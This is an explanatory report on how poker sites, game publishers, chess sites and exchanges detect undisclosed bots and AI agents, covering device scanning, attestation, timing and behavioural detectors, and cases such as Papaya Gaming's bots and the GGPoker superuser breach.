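# Detecting undisclosed AI agents that compete with people in markets and games

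## What counts as an undisclosed machine competitor

An undisclosed machine competitor is a computer program that competes against people in a game or market when nobody has told those people, or the business that runs the venue, that it is a machine. These programs, usually called bots, play online poker for money, collect goods in multiplayer games, choose moves on chess sites and place orders on exchanges. Some venues forbid bots, some allow them if they are labelled, and some have secretly run their own. Poker sites, game publishers, chess sites and financial regulators have spent more than twenty years finding and policing them. AI systems that browse and buy for their users now create the same problem for shops and other institutions built for people.

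The first bot that anyone could buy was WinHoldEm, an online poker program. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* (Kushner, 2005) profiled its maker, Ray Bornert, a former engineer at a casino-software company, who put it on sale on Super Bowl Sunday 2004. A version that only analysed poker hands cost $25, and a year of the full version, which played by itself and had a module for sharing hidden cards with other users at the same table, cost $200. WinHoldEm read the cards and chips off the screen, applied yes-or-no formulas that users wrote themselves or copied from poker manuals, and called, raised or folded accordingly. In an early test, it won $30 overnight in a small tournament after Bornert left it running and went to bed.

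Within weeks of the launch, poker sites were scanning for WinHoldEm and removing its users before they could cash out. The marketing director of PartyPoker told Kushner that the company was "making sure we never have bots on our site". Bornert thought nobody could keep that promise. He believed online poker was already full of players using software, and that honest players should use it too. The two men disagreed about what software was doing at the tables, whether it should be there, and what the sites were telling their customers about it.

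### Why a machine gains

An online poker site's server deals each player cards that only that player can see, collects the bets and pays out the pot minus a small percentage called the rake. Players connect through a client, the program on their own device that displays the table and sends back their choices. Winning mostly requires making small decisions correctly for hours. People get tired or distracted, or go on "tilt", the reckless play that tends to follow a big loss. TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots* attributes much of the fear of bots to their lack of these weaknesses. A bot's owner can also run many copies.

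The poker bots of 2004 could play for hours without tiring, but they lost to good players and made their money in small pots at low-stakes tables full of beginners. By 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had won $1,766,250 in chips from four professionals at two-player no-limit poker, according to Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*. Researchers at the University of Alberta had also solved a simpler two-player form of the game. One of them, Michael Bowling, told Inside Science that a person could play the program twelve hours a day for 70 years and still not tell it from a perfect player. Ordinary players can now buy solvers, programs that compute near-unbeatable poker strategies.

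In a multiplayer game, a server tracks a shared world while each player's client sends in movements, shots and purchases. In shooting games, software has an advantage because it can aim faster than a person can. In role-playing games, players earn currency and equipment by repeating the same tasks, and a bot can repeat them all night on a hundred accounts.

A chess server pairs people of similar rating and runs their clocks. Both players see the whole board, so the machine's advantage is almost entirely skill. An engine, a program that computes the best moves, beats the world champion even when it runs on a phone, and the phone doesn't need to be connected to the chess site.

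An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell a share or contract at each price. It typically fills the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest, so arriving a fraction of a millisecond sooner can be worth money. A computer can also watch thousands of prices at once.

### Bots, assistance and AI agents

A bot is software that chooses and carries out actions in a game or market by itself. Real-time assistance is advice from software that a human player follows during the game. One poker site's rulebook, *Third Party Tools and Services* (2015), covered the two in separate clauses. One clause banned any tool that "plays without human intervention", as well as tools that only reduced the need for a human, such as an "auto-folder". The other banned live advice that went beyond reporting statistics.

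An AI agent is a bot that is built on a general AI model and can pursue a goal across many programs and websites, including websites its makers never prepared it for. By contrast, the poker bot WinHoldEm depended so heavily on reading the screen that its users had to lock their display options to known settings, as Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots* noted from the bot's support pages.

An account can switch between machine and human control within a night. TechRadar describes a poker player, Trebek, who spotted three bots and decided to win some money from them before reporting them. The bots nearly always folded when someone raised their bets, so he kept raising, and this worked for hours. Then the owner of one bot noticed the losses and took over, and the account began to play differently and type in the chat box. Strictly, then, whether a machine is acting has to be judged for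 each hand, move or order, although venues nearly always punish whole accounts.

That question is separate from whether the venue allows the machine, since a venue can change its rules while the software stays the same. Miller (2026) reports in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* that GGPoker, a large poker site, set 1 December 2026 as the date for enforcing a ban on all third-party poker software. The ban covers heads-up displays, which show statistics about each opponent and which serious players had treated as ordinary equipment. According to PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026), the site was responding to a scandal over a "superuser", an account able to see other players' hidden cards.

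A third question is whether the machine has been disclosed to the venue, to the other participants, or to both. An operator may tell the venue but not the other participants, or the venue may already know because the bots are its own.

### Ban, label or keep quiet

A venue can choose among three policies on bots, the first of which is a ban. Zynga, which runs a poker app, prohibits automation software and also promises that it does not put its own bots into games against real users. Many bans lack that promise, which matters because a rule against customers' bots leaves the company free to run its own.

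A market or game can also admit machines under a label, a mark on an account, order or request that says a machine is acting. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) requires every order sent to its Chicago-based futures exchanges to include a field recording whether it came by manual or automated means. A general warning is weaker than a label. The British Gambling Commission's *RTS 16*, for example, aims to make poker customers aware that they may face a bot. In the early years of the poker bot WinHoldEm, Princeton CITP's *Online Poker and Unenforceable Rules*, a blog post from the university's technology-policy centre, proposed going further and opening tables only for bots, where programmers could compete with each other.

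The remaining policy is to admit machines without disclosing it. A venue can do this deliberately, or drift into it by banning bots in its terms of service but making little effort to detect them. Poker sites have an obvious incentive to neglect enforcement, since bots pay rake too.

### Four hard cases

When a poker player copies a solver's advice by hand, the software chooses and the human clicks, so the player is using real-time assistance and is not a bot. The difference matters little to the opponent, who is losing money to the solver's strategy either way. GGPoker's terms, which Patrickson quotes, treat the two cases alike because the rule covers who makes the decision, regardless of who clicks: "Any decision made at the poker table must be made solely by you."

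A ban on machine assistance is hard to enforce. Even if a site could establish that human hands were on the keyboard, the Princeton CITP post objected, it could not tell whether a bot was advising the human. One reader replied that a person with a bot looks just like a skilled and lucky person without one. That is true of a single hand but less obviously true of ten thousand. The rule itself poses a more awkward problem. Poker sites generally let players study with solvers between sessions, so a player may use a solver's answer from memory but is cheating if they read the same answer off a second screen, even though the bets are identical. Memorising has become so common that it has changed the game. "Machines have taught us to play better, more boring poker," the journalist Kit Chellel wrote in an article quoted in Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker*. The ban on assistance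 therefore protects a contest of memory and judgement under pressure, but it does not keep machine strategy out of the game.

Suppose an algorithm proposes buying 500 shares at a certain price, but the order reaches the exchange only if a trader approves it. European law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, such as timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority keeps the same wording in its handbook, under *algorithmic trading*. A firm might well argue that human intervention is more than limited when a trader can veto every order.

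The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, does not accept the argument. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that the trader's approval "does not negate the fact" that an algorithm has determined the order's parameters. On this reading, a trade falls outside the definition only if a human has determined all of them. The briefing is non-binding guidance, and its reading is a little hard to reconcile with the words "limited or no", which seem to have been meant to exclude something. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer to a question from the industry, does exclude software that only draws a trader's attention to an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. A trade prompted by an alert that a share looks cheap can therefore still count as human, unlike one where the trader accepts a proposal that already includes the price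 and size.

CME Group distinguishes automated from manual orders partly by how they reach the exchange. Automated entry covers orders "generated and/or routed without human intervention", including any order that a computer system generates. Manual entry means that an individual enters the order directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and that it goes to the exchange in full. If a person types in a large order and software then manages its submission, the order is automated. Approving a ready-made order with one click probably counts as automated too. But a trader who reads an algorithm's proposal on one screen and retypes it on another seems to fit the definition of manual entry, though the trade would still count as algorithmic under ESMA's test if the algorithm had set the price. Solvers raise the same problem, and ESMA and GGPoker handle it in much the same way, by looking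 at who or what determined the content of the decision.

**A shopper's browser assistant buys for them.** The shopper asks for a coffee grinder of a certain kind, and the assistant searches, compares, fills the basket and pays. A machine is acting, even though a person set the goal. The law may still treat the act as the shopper's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, a US appeals court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The shopper has given the assistant permission, but the shop may not have.

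An assistant that buys a grinder for someone may face little competition. If the shop has plenty of grinders in stock, no other customer loses anything to the assistant, and only the shop has a reason to want disclosure. If the same assistant, with the same code, tries to buy one of a few hundred concert tickets that go on sale at noon, it is a machine competitor in the full sense because it is racing people who are clicking for themselves.

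**A poker site fills its own tables with bots.** The best-documented example comes from a related business, phone games such as solitaire and bingo played for cash prizes. Papaya Gaming entered that market in 2019 and needed enough players to fill its tournaments at any hour, so it used bots to make up the numbers. The judge hearing a rival's lawsuit described two kinds (Cote, 2025, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*). "Liquidity" bots took empty places so that tournaments would finish quickly. "Tailored" bots filled every place except the customer's, with scores set so that the customer finished where Papaya wanted. More than 200 times, Papaya told customers who asked whether their opponents were real that it did not use bots. It closed the accounts of two customers who had voiced suspicions.

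The bots described in Tushnet (2026), *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, are a borderline case because they did not play. They were scores that an algorithm assigned and displayed with usernames and profiles, so a detector looking for inhuman reflexes would have had no play to examine. Yet it would be strange to exclude them because the software was so simple, since customers were paying to compete against people who did not exist. The trial evidence indicated that between 2021 and 2024 the platform had about 13 million bot participants and about 11 million human ones, and that tailored bots operated in roughly a quarter of 2.6 billion tournaments.

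The case also shows that permission and disclosure are separate issues. In July 2026 the court awarded the rival, Skillz, $719 million, and Papaya said that it was pursuing all available options, including appeal. But the judge refused to bar Papaya from using bots in future, because the wrong at issue was false advertising, not bot use itself. Papaya had argued that the damages should be calculated as if it had kept its bots and dropped the false claims. The court found that this would have been impossible, because consumers would not have wanted to play against bots and payment processors would not have served a company that admitted to using them.

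### Who is harmed

Opponents lose first, and at poker they tend to be the weakest players, because they are the easiest to win money from. Kurt Lange, who ran a company selling poker-training software, told Kushner, "If anyone's losing money because of the bots, it's the players." A bad bot can lose money to its opponents, as three did to Trebek, but he won because he knew they were bots and adjusted. Everyone else at those tables lacked that information, which was worth money, so concealment does some harm even when the bot is mediocre.

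Bots also harm honest winners, though this harm is harder to count. Once players know that bots are present, they start to see an unusually good result as evidence of one. Coding Horror described this effect in free online games with no money at stake. The loser cannot know whether the winner was better or cheated, and the doubt spoils the game for both. At a cash table, an honest winner can also lose their account if the site wrongly suspects them of cheating.

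Venues are harmed last, and slowly. A poker site collects its rake whoever wins, so early operators could call bots no great problem while quietly hunting them. They hunted bots because customers had come to play people. If customers doubted that they were, "you would lose credibility fast," the director of operations at Paradise Poker told Kushner. According to Chellel, recreational players supply the money that professionals win and from which the site takes its percentage, so the game's economy collapses if they leave. Honest venues can also lose business to dishonest ones well before that happens. In the two years before Papaya gave up its bots in late 2023, its revenue rose from $163 million to $461 million, according to Tushnet, while revenue at Skillz, which had built its market by recruiting actual players, fell from $384 million to $152 million.

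## Evidence from the player's device

A venue that suspects a player is using a bot can start by checking the player's computer. The evidence there can be unusually direct. If the venue finds a known poker bot in the computer's memory, it doesn't have to judge whether the player's bets were too good for a human. But the computer belongs to the player, who can disguise the bot or move it to a different device.

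### Scanning for known programs

In 2005 Blizzard Entertainment added a scanner called Warden to its multiplayer game World of Warcraft. One part of Warden searched the computer's memory before the player could connect. Another ran at intervals during play and looked for patterns of code from known bots. A US appeals court later described Warden in MDY v. Blizzard, a case about a bot called Glider.

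Scanning for known bots works like antivirus software. The publisher's staff obtain a bot, find a stretch of its code that no legitimate program should contain, and add it to a list. The scanner compares the list with the memory of the player's computer and reports any match to the server. Blizzard sent the checks for its scanner, Warden, from the server, so it could change them without releasing a new version of the game.

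A match is good evidence that a particular program was on the computer at a particular time. A clean scan is much weaker evidence that no bot was running, because a bot that one person wrote for private use may never be listed. Players can also hide listed programs. Late in 2005, some World of Warcraft players used copy-protection software from Sony BMG's music CDs to hide cheats from Warden, the game's anti-cheat program. The software concealed any file whose name began with certain characters.

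Newer scanners also look for signs that a player is hiding software. GeoComply's *Poker Integrity*, a sales page for one such scanner, lists code injected into the poker client, solvers renamed "calculator.exe" and virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. A clean scan shows, at most, that the scanner found none of the things it looked for. It therefore cannot support the promise that the page suggests a poker site could make to its customers, "We know you are playing against a human."

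A venue can also inspect the messages its client sends to the server. In late 2023 GGPoker banned an account named Moneytaker69 after finding what it called "abnormal game client packets". According to Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines ‘Superuser’ Breach*, the company fixed a weakness in the client and confiscated $29,795, but it had begun looking only after other players raised concerns. This kind of check catches people who tamper with the client, but it misses a bot that clicks the client's ordinary buttons, because the resulting messages are ordinary too.

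### Drivers that load with the operating system

An ordinary program can inspect the rest of the computer only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. A cheat that runs in the kernel as a driver can therefore falsify the information a scanner receives.

Riot Games responded with Vanguard, which it launched with the shooting game Valorant in 2020 and extended to League of Legends, a team battle game, in 2024. On Windows, part of Vanguard is itself a driver that loads when the computer starts, so it can watch other drivers load and block the ones with weaknesses that cheats are known to exploit. A player who turns Vanguard off has to restart the computer before playing again.

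League of Legends had a particular problem with bots that levelled up accounts for sale. New accounts must reach level 30 before they can enter ranked matches, and many buyers would rather pay than put in the hours. Riot reported that this kind of bot play fell steeply after it introduced Vanguard. Riot is the only source for that comparison, and it counted the bots with its own detectors, so the later count would miss any bot that escaped Vanguard. A large fall is still plausible, because levelling accounts is profitable only if an operator can run many copies of the game cheaply, and Vanguard does not allow the game to run in virtual machines.

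### Proof from the hardware

A cheat that starts before the anti-cheat driver can feed false information to the driver too. Hardware attestation addresses this by using a chip, usually the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on PCs, to provide signed evidence of how the computer started.

As the computer starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece, a short number that changes if the software changes, and sends it to the chip before handing over control. The chip keeps a running value, which software can update only by this rule:

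new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The final value depends on every item and on their order, so a program that loads late cannot erase the trace of one that loaded early. To check the computer, the venue's server sends it a random number. The chip signs that number and its running value with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the running value with those that approved systems produce. The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer. Google and Apple offer app makers related checks for phones.

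Attestation can show that a computer started with approved software, but an approved copy of Windows will run almost any program its owner installs afterwards, including a bot. The cryptographic identities now proposed for web agents identify who operates the agent instead. The hardware can also be faulty. In December 2025 Riot disclosed that motherboards from several large manufacturers reported a memory protection as active before it was, so a plug-in card could briefly tamper with memory undetected during start-up.

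### Device fingerprints

A venue can identify a device by combining details such as its disk's serial number, graphics card, screen size, fonts and time zone. Few of these are unusual alone, but the combination, called a fingerprint, can be close to unique. In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, measured about 470,000 web browsers and found that 83.6% had a fingerprint that no other browser in the sample shared. The average fingerprint carried at least 18.1 bits of information, so a randomly chosen browser would match only about one in 287,000 others.

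Device fingerprints help a venue block banned players who return under new names and notice when forty accounts share one laptop. They don't show whether software is choosing the moves. They can also mislead, because honest siblings may share a computer and a bot operator can avoid a match by buying a second one.

### Screens, cameras and second devices

The deepest scans work best against cheats that have to interfere with the game. A cheat in a shooting game, for example, may read the client's memory to find opponents hidden behind walls. A poker or chess bot doesn't have to do this, because the screen shows everything a player is entitled to know. It can take screenshots, work out a move and send ordinary mouse clicks. To a scanner, this looks much like a screen recorder running beside a program for keyboard shortcuts. General AI agents that operate a computer often work the same way,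 and their owners may have installed them for legitimate reasons.

A scan of the player's device may find nothing if the software runs on a second device. A chess player can copy the position into an engine on a phone and play its move by hand. A scan of the computer would show only a chess client and a human's mouse input, just as it would if the player were honest.

Somebody has to watch the room to see whether a player is using a phone. Chess.com uses a program called Proctor to supervise players in events with prize money, including Titled Tuesday, its regular tournament for grandmasters and other titled players. In *Fair Play Update* (Rozovsky), the site's director of fair play credits Proctor and his staff with "clean events". He gives no figures for cheating before and after Proctor was introduced, and "clean" can only mean that the staff found little or nothing. Supervision can rule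 out the crudest methods, such as a phone on the desk, but not a hidden earpiece or a helper outside the camera's view.

Camera monitoring is also hard to extend to everyone. Most casual players would not accept a camera, and no staff could watch them all. In December 2025, Chess.com closed 136,000 accounts for cheating, and it separately reported closing 11 titled players' accounts for violations.

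### GGPoker and the compromised tools

The superuser scandal behind GGPoker's software ban involved no bot, but it led the company to police its customers' computers much as game publishers do. *The cheat in the car* (O'Sullivan, 2026) retells the story from a WIRED investigation. On 25 September a professional player, referred to as Alex, ran into a database problem while analysing his results. An AI assistant working on something else found that his computer had MeshAgent, a program for viewing and controlling a machine remotely. Alex worked out that somebody had watched eleven of his sessions. The same opponent had been at the table in ten of them.

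Four days later, an anonymous security researcher announced on X that a hidden agent had reached about 30 high-stakes players through compromised poker software. Whoever ran it could supposedly see the players' cards and take over their mouse and keyboard (Sofen, 2026, *Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?*). The poker sites' servers had dealt the cards correctly and shown them only to their owners, but the attacker was looking at the owners' screens.

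He had got in through the update system of Jurojin, a program that helps people play several tables at once. Jurojin's makers said that an attacker had intermittently swapped the update sent to one group of users for a tampered version, which sometimes contained the remote-access tool. *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement* (Sofen, 2026) quotes them calling him "a known cheater aiming at specific opponents". They said the tampering ran from June 2025 to June 2026, although Miller later gave the end date as January 2026. A similar program, IntuitiveTables, was compromised through its developer's own computer. In one of the two programs, the malicious code checked whether the user's name was on a list of targets and otherwise did nothing unusual, which helps explain why it lasted so long.

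O'Sullivan reports WIRED's estimate that the losses were $1.5 million to $4 million. InternetUA's *Карти на стіл. Сотні гравців в онлайн-покер стали жертвами хакерської атаки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, says that Jurojin knew of about 30 targets but that the victims probably number in the hundreds. It also says that one poker site had blocked the cheater before anybody knew about the malware, because he won abnormally often and played strangely. Another site reportedly let him keep playing despite complaints, said it had found no evidence that the attack affected its games, and refused to compensate players.

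GGPoker announced its response on 15 October. *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (Walsh, 2026) lists ten programs that players must close before opening the client, including Jurojin, Intuitive Tables and the popular hand-tracking program PokerTracker 4. The list also includes AutoHotkey, a keystroke-automation tool that many people use for work unrelated to poker. GGPoker said it banned these programs because they may read game data or automate actions in ways it cannot see or control. The ban also covers any other third-party poker software or automation tool.

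Accounts differ on how much this changed. Miller describes heads-up displays as newly banned, but Patrickson, whose site earns commission from GGPoker, says in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban* that GGPoker had never allowed any except its own. Many of the listed tools were already unusable at GGPoker's tables, according to USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026). The practical difference is that GGPoker's client will not run while any of them is open, even if the player is using it only on another site. General window managers such as PowerToys are still allowed.

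The original announcement set no penalty. GGPoker later said that from 1 December its client would automatically look for banned tools and warn players who had them open. It said players who ignored the warnings could face suspension or a permanent ban. Toolmakers can get their products off the warning list only by removing all compatibility with GGPoker's network. On 23 October, the company began upgrading its own features for playing several tables at once, to replace some of what players were losing.

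The company also added four optional security features. One of them, Screen Guard, keeps the tables out of screenshots, recordings and remote-viewing programs. It might have protected Alex. It could also stop a bot from reading the tables through ordinary screenshots, but the bot's owner can leave it off. The company introduced a check for abnormally high win rates as well, which examines players' decisions and needs no data from their devices. GGPoker also traced the money to a cryptocurrency wallet and reported it to the exchange Coinbase and to law enforcement.

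The scanning is only days old, so its effect can't yet be measured by comparing before and after. The ban should make another attack through poker tools harder, since fewer players will have them running during a game. It is less promising for finding bots, because it lists well-known commercial products, not private bots. It would not have exposed the spy either, because the malware was on his victims' computers. The site that stopped him early did so by looking at how he played.

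### The privacy and security objection

Ever since Blizzard introduced its scanner, Warden, people have objected that scanning searches every customer's device to catch a few cheaters. In 2005 the security researcher Greg Hoglund monitored Warden and reported that it read the titles of all open windows, which could reveal the subject of an email or the name of a person in a chat. Blizzard replied that Warden looked only for cheating software and did not collect personal information.

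Kernel drivers add a security risk because a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole computer. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the anti-cheat driver from the game Genshin Impact to shut down antivirus software before installing ransomware. The attackers could install the driver themselves, so even computers without the game were vulnerable. An anti-cheat company's staff can also abuse their access to players' computers. In 2013 customers of ESEA, a competitive gaming company, discovered that its anti-cheat program had been mining bitcoin on their computers.

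Riot's main reply is that cheats already run in the kernel, where a scanner with less access cannot reliably find them. It has also said that Vanguard's driver does not itself collect or send personal information, and that players can uninstall it at any time, though they cannot play without it. In 2020, Riot offered up to $100,000 to anyone who reported a serious flaw. These are reasonable precautions, but players still have to trust Riot about most of this, because publishing the code would also help cheat developers.

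The reply is strongest for shooting games, where many cheats have to get inside the game's software. It is much weaker for poker and chess, where a kernel driver on every customer's computer would impose the same risks, but a player could evade it by running an engine on a phone.

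## Evidence from timing, movement and routine

A venue's server receives every command a player sends and records when it arrived. Collecting these records requires little or no access to the player's computer, so the venue can use them even when a bot runs on a device that cannot be scanned. A bot's commands may arrive too fast or too evenly for a human to have sent them, or continue for more hours than anyone could stay awake. Most published research concerns large online role-playing games (MMORPGs), where bots repeat profitable tasks for days and the servers keep detailed logs.

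### Tests that interrupt the game

Game companies first tried to detect bots by questioning suspicious players. In the 2000s, staff patrolled some role-playing games to do this, a practice that Chen, Jiang and colleagues called "labor-intensive and ineffective". A CAPTCHA automates the questioning. It is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that a computer can set and mark, and that most people pass but current programs fail.

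In *Preventing Bots from Playing Online Games*, Golle and Ducheneaut (2005) examined how tests that tell people from bots might be built into games. They distinguished human presence, where a person supplies some of the input, from human play, where a person supplies all of it. An ordinary CAPTCHA can establish only presence, because in online poker, for example, a bot could choose every bet while its owner answered the tests. Establishing presence would still help a poker site, because an operator who needs a person beside every bot can't cheaply run a hundred of them.

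A single test at login achieves little, because a bot's operator can pass it and then start the bot. Repeated tests annoy everyone, and the operator can forward them to low-paid workers elsewhere. Setting up that relay may cost too much for someone who wants one free email account, but a bot operator can spread the cost over thousands of tests.

Golle and Ducheneaut suggested disguising the tests as part of the game. For example, a character might need a hunting licence, which the player would get by identifying an animal in a picture. They also designed a sealed token like a small calculator. It displays a number, the player types that number on its keypad, and it then shows a code to enter in the game. The token is harder to pass to a stranger abroad than a picture, because an operator can send a picture in a second but would have to send the token by post. They also suggested monitoring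 conversations, because no bot in 2005 could keep one up with a human player. AI models can now hold such conversations and identify the animal in the picture.

Their most durable idea was to use the game itself as the test. A successful bot matches people's scores, but it may spend its time in different places or act in a different pattern. The game's operator can measure these differences without interrupting anyone.

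### Keystrokes and mouse movements

Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Battle of Botcraft*, called this passive evidence "human observational proofs". They recorded 55 hours of World of Warcraft played by 30 people, and 40 hours played by ten configurations of Glider, the bot in the MDY v. Blizzard case.

About 16% of Glider's key presses came less than a tenth of a second after the previous one, compared with 3% of people's. Glider finished every mouse drag within 0.3 seconds, while people took longer than that 43% of the time. About 82% of its mouse paths were perfectly straight, compared with 14% of people's. People moved the mouse faster diagonally than horizontally or vertically, which the researchers attributed to the anatomy of the hand, but Glider's speed had no evident connection with direction.

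A programmer can slow a bot down by adding a delay, but matching the shape of the human timing distribution takes more work. Glider's key presses bunched at intervals of 1 second and 5.5 seconds, apparently because it checked the character's position on fixed timers. Human intervals followed a Pareto distribution, with many short gaps and a long tail of rare, much longer ones. An average would hide this difference. For example, a bot that acts every two seconds and a person who waits one second nine times and then eleven seconds once both average two seconds per action.

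Chen et al. (2009) found similar differences in the network traffic of Ragnarok Online, another role-playing game. Bots and people differed in how regularly they sent commands, how their traffic bunched into bursts, and how it responded to network conditions.

A more careful programmer can draw the bot's delays at random from a human-looking distribution, but the delays then don't depend on what is happening in the game. People generally take longer over harder choices. A poker player might fold a hopeless hand in one second and think for fifteen about calling a large bet on the last card. A bot with random delays is just as likely to spend fifteen seconds on the hopeless hand, so a poker site learns more by comparing delays on easy and hard decisions than by pooling them.

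The same comparison might expose a person who copies a solver's advice by hand. Their mouse movements are human, but looking up an answer may take about as long for an easy decision as for a hard one. This timing evidence is weak on its own, because honest players get distracted or play several tables at once. Some deliberately take the same time over every decision to avoid giving opponents information.

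Gianvecchio and colleagues turned their measurements into a detector by training a neural network to score four actions at a time. The detector then decided whether the player was a bot by taking a vote across nine scores. Each verdict required 36 actions, which took an average of 39.6 seconds, excluding idle periods. When the detector was set to avoid false accusations, 99.8% of its verdicts on Glider were correct, and it never mistook a person for a bot.

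That figure is a share of verdicts about a single program, so it does not mean the detector would catch 99.8% of all bots. The researchers also chose the voting rule after comparing results on the same recordings, which probably inflated the figure. Thirty people, most of them playing in a laboratory, are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged one person in ten could still make no errors on a sample of that size. In a smaller trial on a different game, Diablo 2, the researchers adjusted the same network's threshold, and it then identified another bot 86.4% of the time and made no mistakes on five people. Some signs of crude automation therefore carry over from one bot to another.

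A game server normally receives the player's commands but not the path of the mouse, so the method relies on the client on the player's device to report that path. The researchers proposed refusing service to any client that sent no report. A bot could still send a false report, but it would gain little by doing so because it already controls the mouse.

### Long sessions and repeated routes

Session length is the simplest sign of a routine. In role-playing games run by the South Korean publisher NCSoft, most banned accounts had played for more than 130 of the 168 hours in a week. But an operator who learns of a limit on playing time can set the bot to stop just short of it.

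Bots also tend to follow fixed routes between places where monsters or materials appear. *Server-Side Bot Detection in Massive Multiplayer Online Games*, by Mitterhofer, Platzer and colleagues (2009), described a way for a server to detect bots in World of Warcraft by looking for repeated paths in a character's movements. According to Gianvecchio and colleagues, the method needed between 12 and 60 minutes of play. A bot can weaken this evidence by taking random detours on its way to the same monsters.

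A broader measure covers everything the character does. The server divides the player's time into windows of, say, five minutes and counts each type of action in each window. It then measures how alike the windows are. Here are two invented players:

| Player and window | Monsters killed | Items picked up | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first five minutes | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| A, next five minutes | 19 | 20 | 0 |
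| B, first five minutes | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B, next five minutes | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Cosine similarity compares the mix of actions in two windows, each recorded as a row of counts. It equals the sum of the products of matching counts, divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The similarity is 1 if the mix is identical and 0 if the windows have no action in common.

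Player A: (20×19 + 18×20 + 0×0) / (√724 × √761) = 740 / 742.3 = 0.997

Player B: (12×1 + 6×0 + 2×14) / (√184 × √197) = 40 / 190.4 = 0.21

Ten minutes of repetitive play doesn't show that a player is automated, because a person might also spend ten minutes killing wolves. If the similarity stays near 1 for most of a week, it is much harder to explain as human play.

In 2016 Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *You Are a Game Bot!*, tested a variant of this measure on three of NCSoft's games: Lineage, Aion, and Blade & Soul. They compared each window with a fixed row in which every count is 1, instead of comparing windows with each other. They then took the standard deviation of the resulting cosines, σ, and defined self-similarity as:

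H = 1 − σ/2

Player A's two cosines are 0.815 and 0.816, which gives an H of 0.9998. Player B's are 0.851 and 0.617, which gives an H of 0.94. The gap is larger than it looks because counts can't be negative, so H can't fall below 0.75.

The fixed row saves computation but loses some information. If player A stopped fighting and spent the next window picking up 20 items and sending 18 messages, the cosine with the fixed row would not change. Such coincidences should matter less with more than a hundred types of event and a week of windows. A character that hardly plays also gets a high H, since nearly all its windows are the same. The researchers therefore combined H with 13 other features, including playing time, character level and the number of trades.

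They scored their detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Self-similarity alone scored 0.90 for Lineage, 0.96 for Aion and 0.83 for Blade & Soul. Adding the other features raised the scores to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.94. Each test used only 260 to 346 characters, but NCSoft deployed the system and had banned more than 15,000 bot users by the time the paper appeared.

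A check for self-similarity is harder to evade than a limit on playing time, because an operator who varies the bot's behavior probably gives up income. Lee and colleagues found that characters with higher self-similarity tended to earn more.

The system could miss someone who played for a few hours and then left a bot running, because the mixed record could stay below the threshold. It could also miss bots that played only briefly. During the trial, many such bots appeared on one new server, averaging under ten hours a week, compared with about 160 for ordinary bots. Prices for game goods there were at least ten times higher than on established servers, so even a few hours of play could be profitable. These bots were easier to spot from their trading links than from their routines.

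### Larger samples and different styles of play

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, used a much larger sample, 88 days of Aion logs from 2010 covering 49,739 characters, of which NCSoft had identified 7,702 as bots. Harvesting clearly separated bots from people. The researchers thought it almost impossible for a person to gather more than 1,000 items in a day, but 60% of the bots gathered over 5,000. Bots also stayed much longer in parties, the temporary teams that players form for difficult missions. Four-fifths of bots averaged more than 4 hours 10 minutes per party, while four-fifths of human players averaged under 2 hours 20 minutes.

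Their best detector used 62 features and agreed with NCSoft's ban list 96.06% of the time. Because about 85% of the characters were human, a detector that flagged nobody would have agreed with the list about 85% of the time. Their detector flagged 74.2% of the listed bots (its sensitivity), and 95.6% of the characters it flagged were listed bots.

People who play very long hours are the obvious candidates for false accusation. In *Understand Watchdogs*, Park, Park and Kim (2020) used Aion data from the same period to study which features detectors relied on. Playing time per day looked like the most important feature in one of their models. When they removed it, along with the number of items obtained, accuracy did not fall, presumably because other features carried much the same information. They then moved some human players into a separate class called "heavy users", and false positives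 dropped from 881 to 327. However, they defined that class using features they had picked by examining the detector's mistakes, so some of the improvement came from how the class was defined.

Ordinary players also differ from one another. A player who explores the map leaves a very different record from one who fights all day. In *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles*, Chung, Park and colleagues (2013) therefore grouped players by behaviour and trained a separate detector for each group. They tested this on 30,825 players of Yulgang Online, a Korean role-playing game, recording a summary of each player's activity every five minutes for a month.

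With all 17 features, the grouped detectors reached 96.20% accuracy, against 94.27% for a single detector. Sorting helped much more with only the 12 basic counts and positions, raising accuracy from 84.72% to 91.50%. The extra five features, such as monsters killed per distance travelled, seem to have given much of the same benefit as sorting.

### Scoring a detector against a ban list

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which players are bots. They usually rely on the publisher's ban list and treat everyone else as human. This is the main weakness of the research, because any bot the publisher missed is counted as human.

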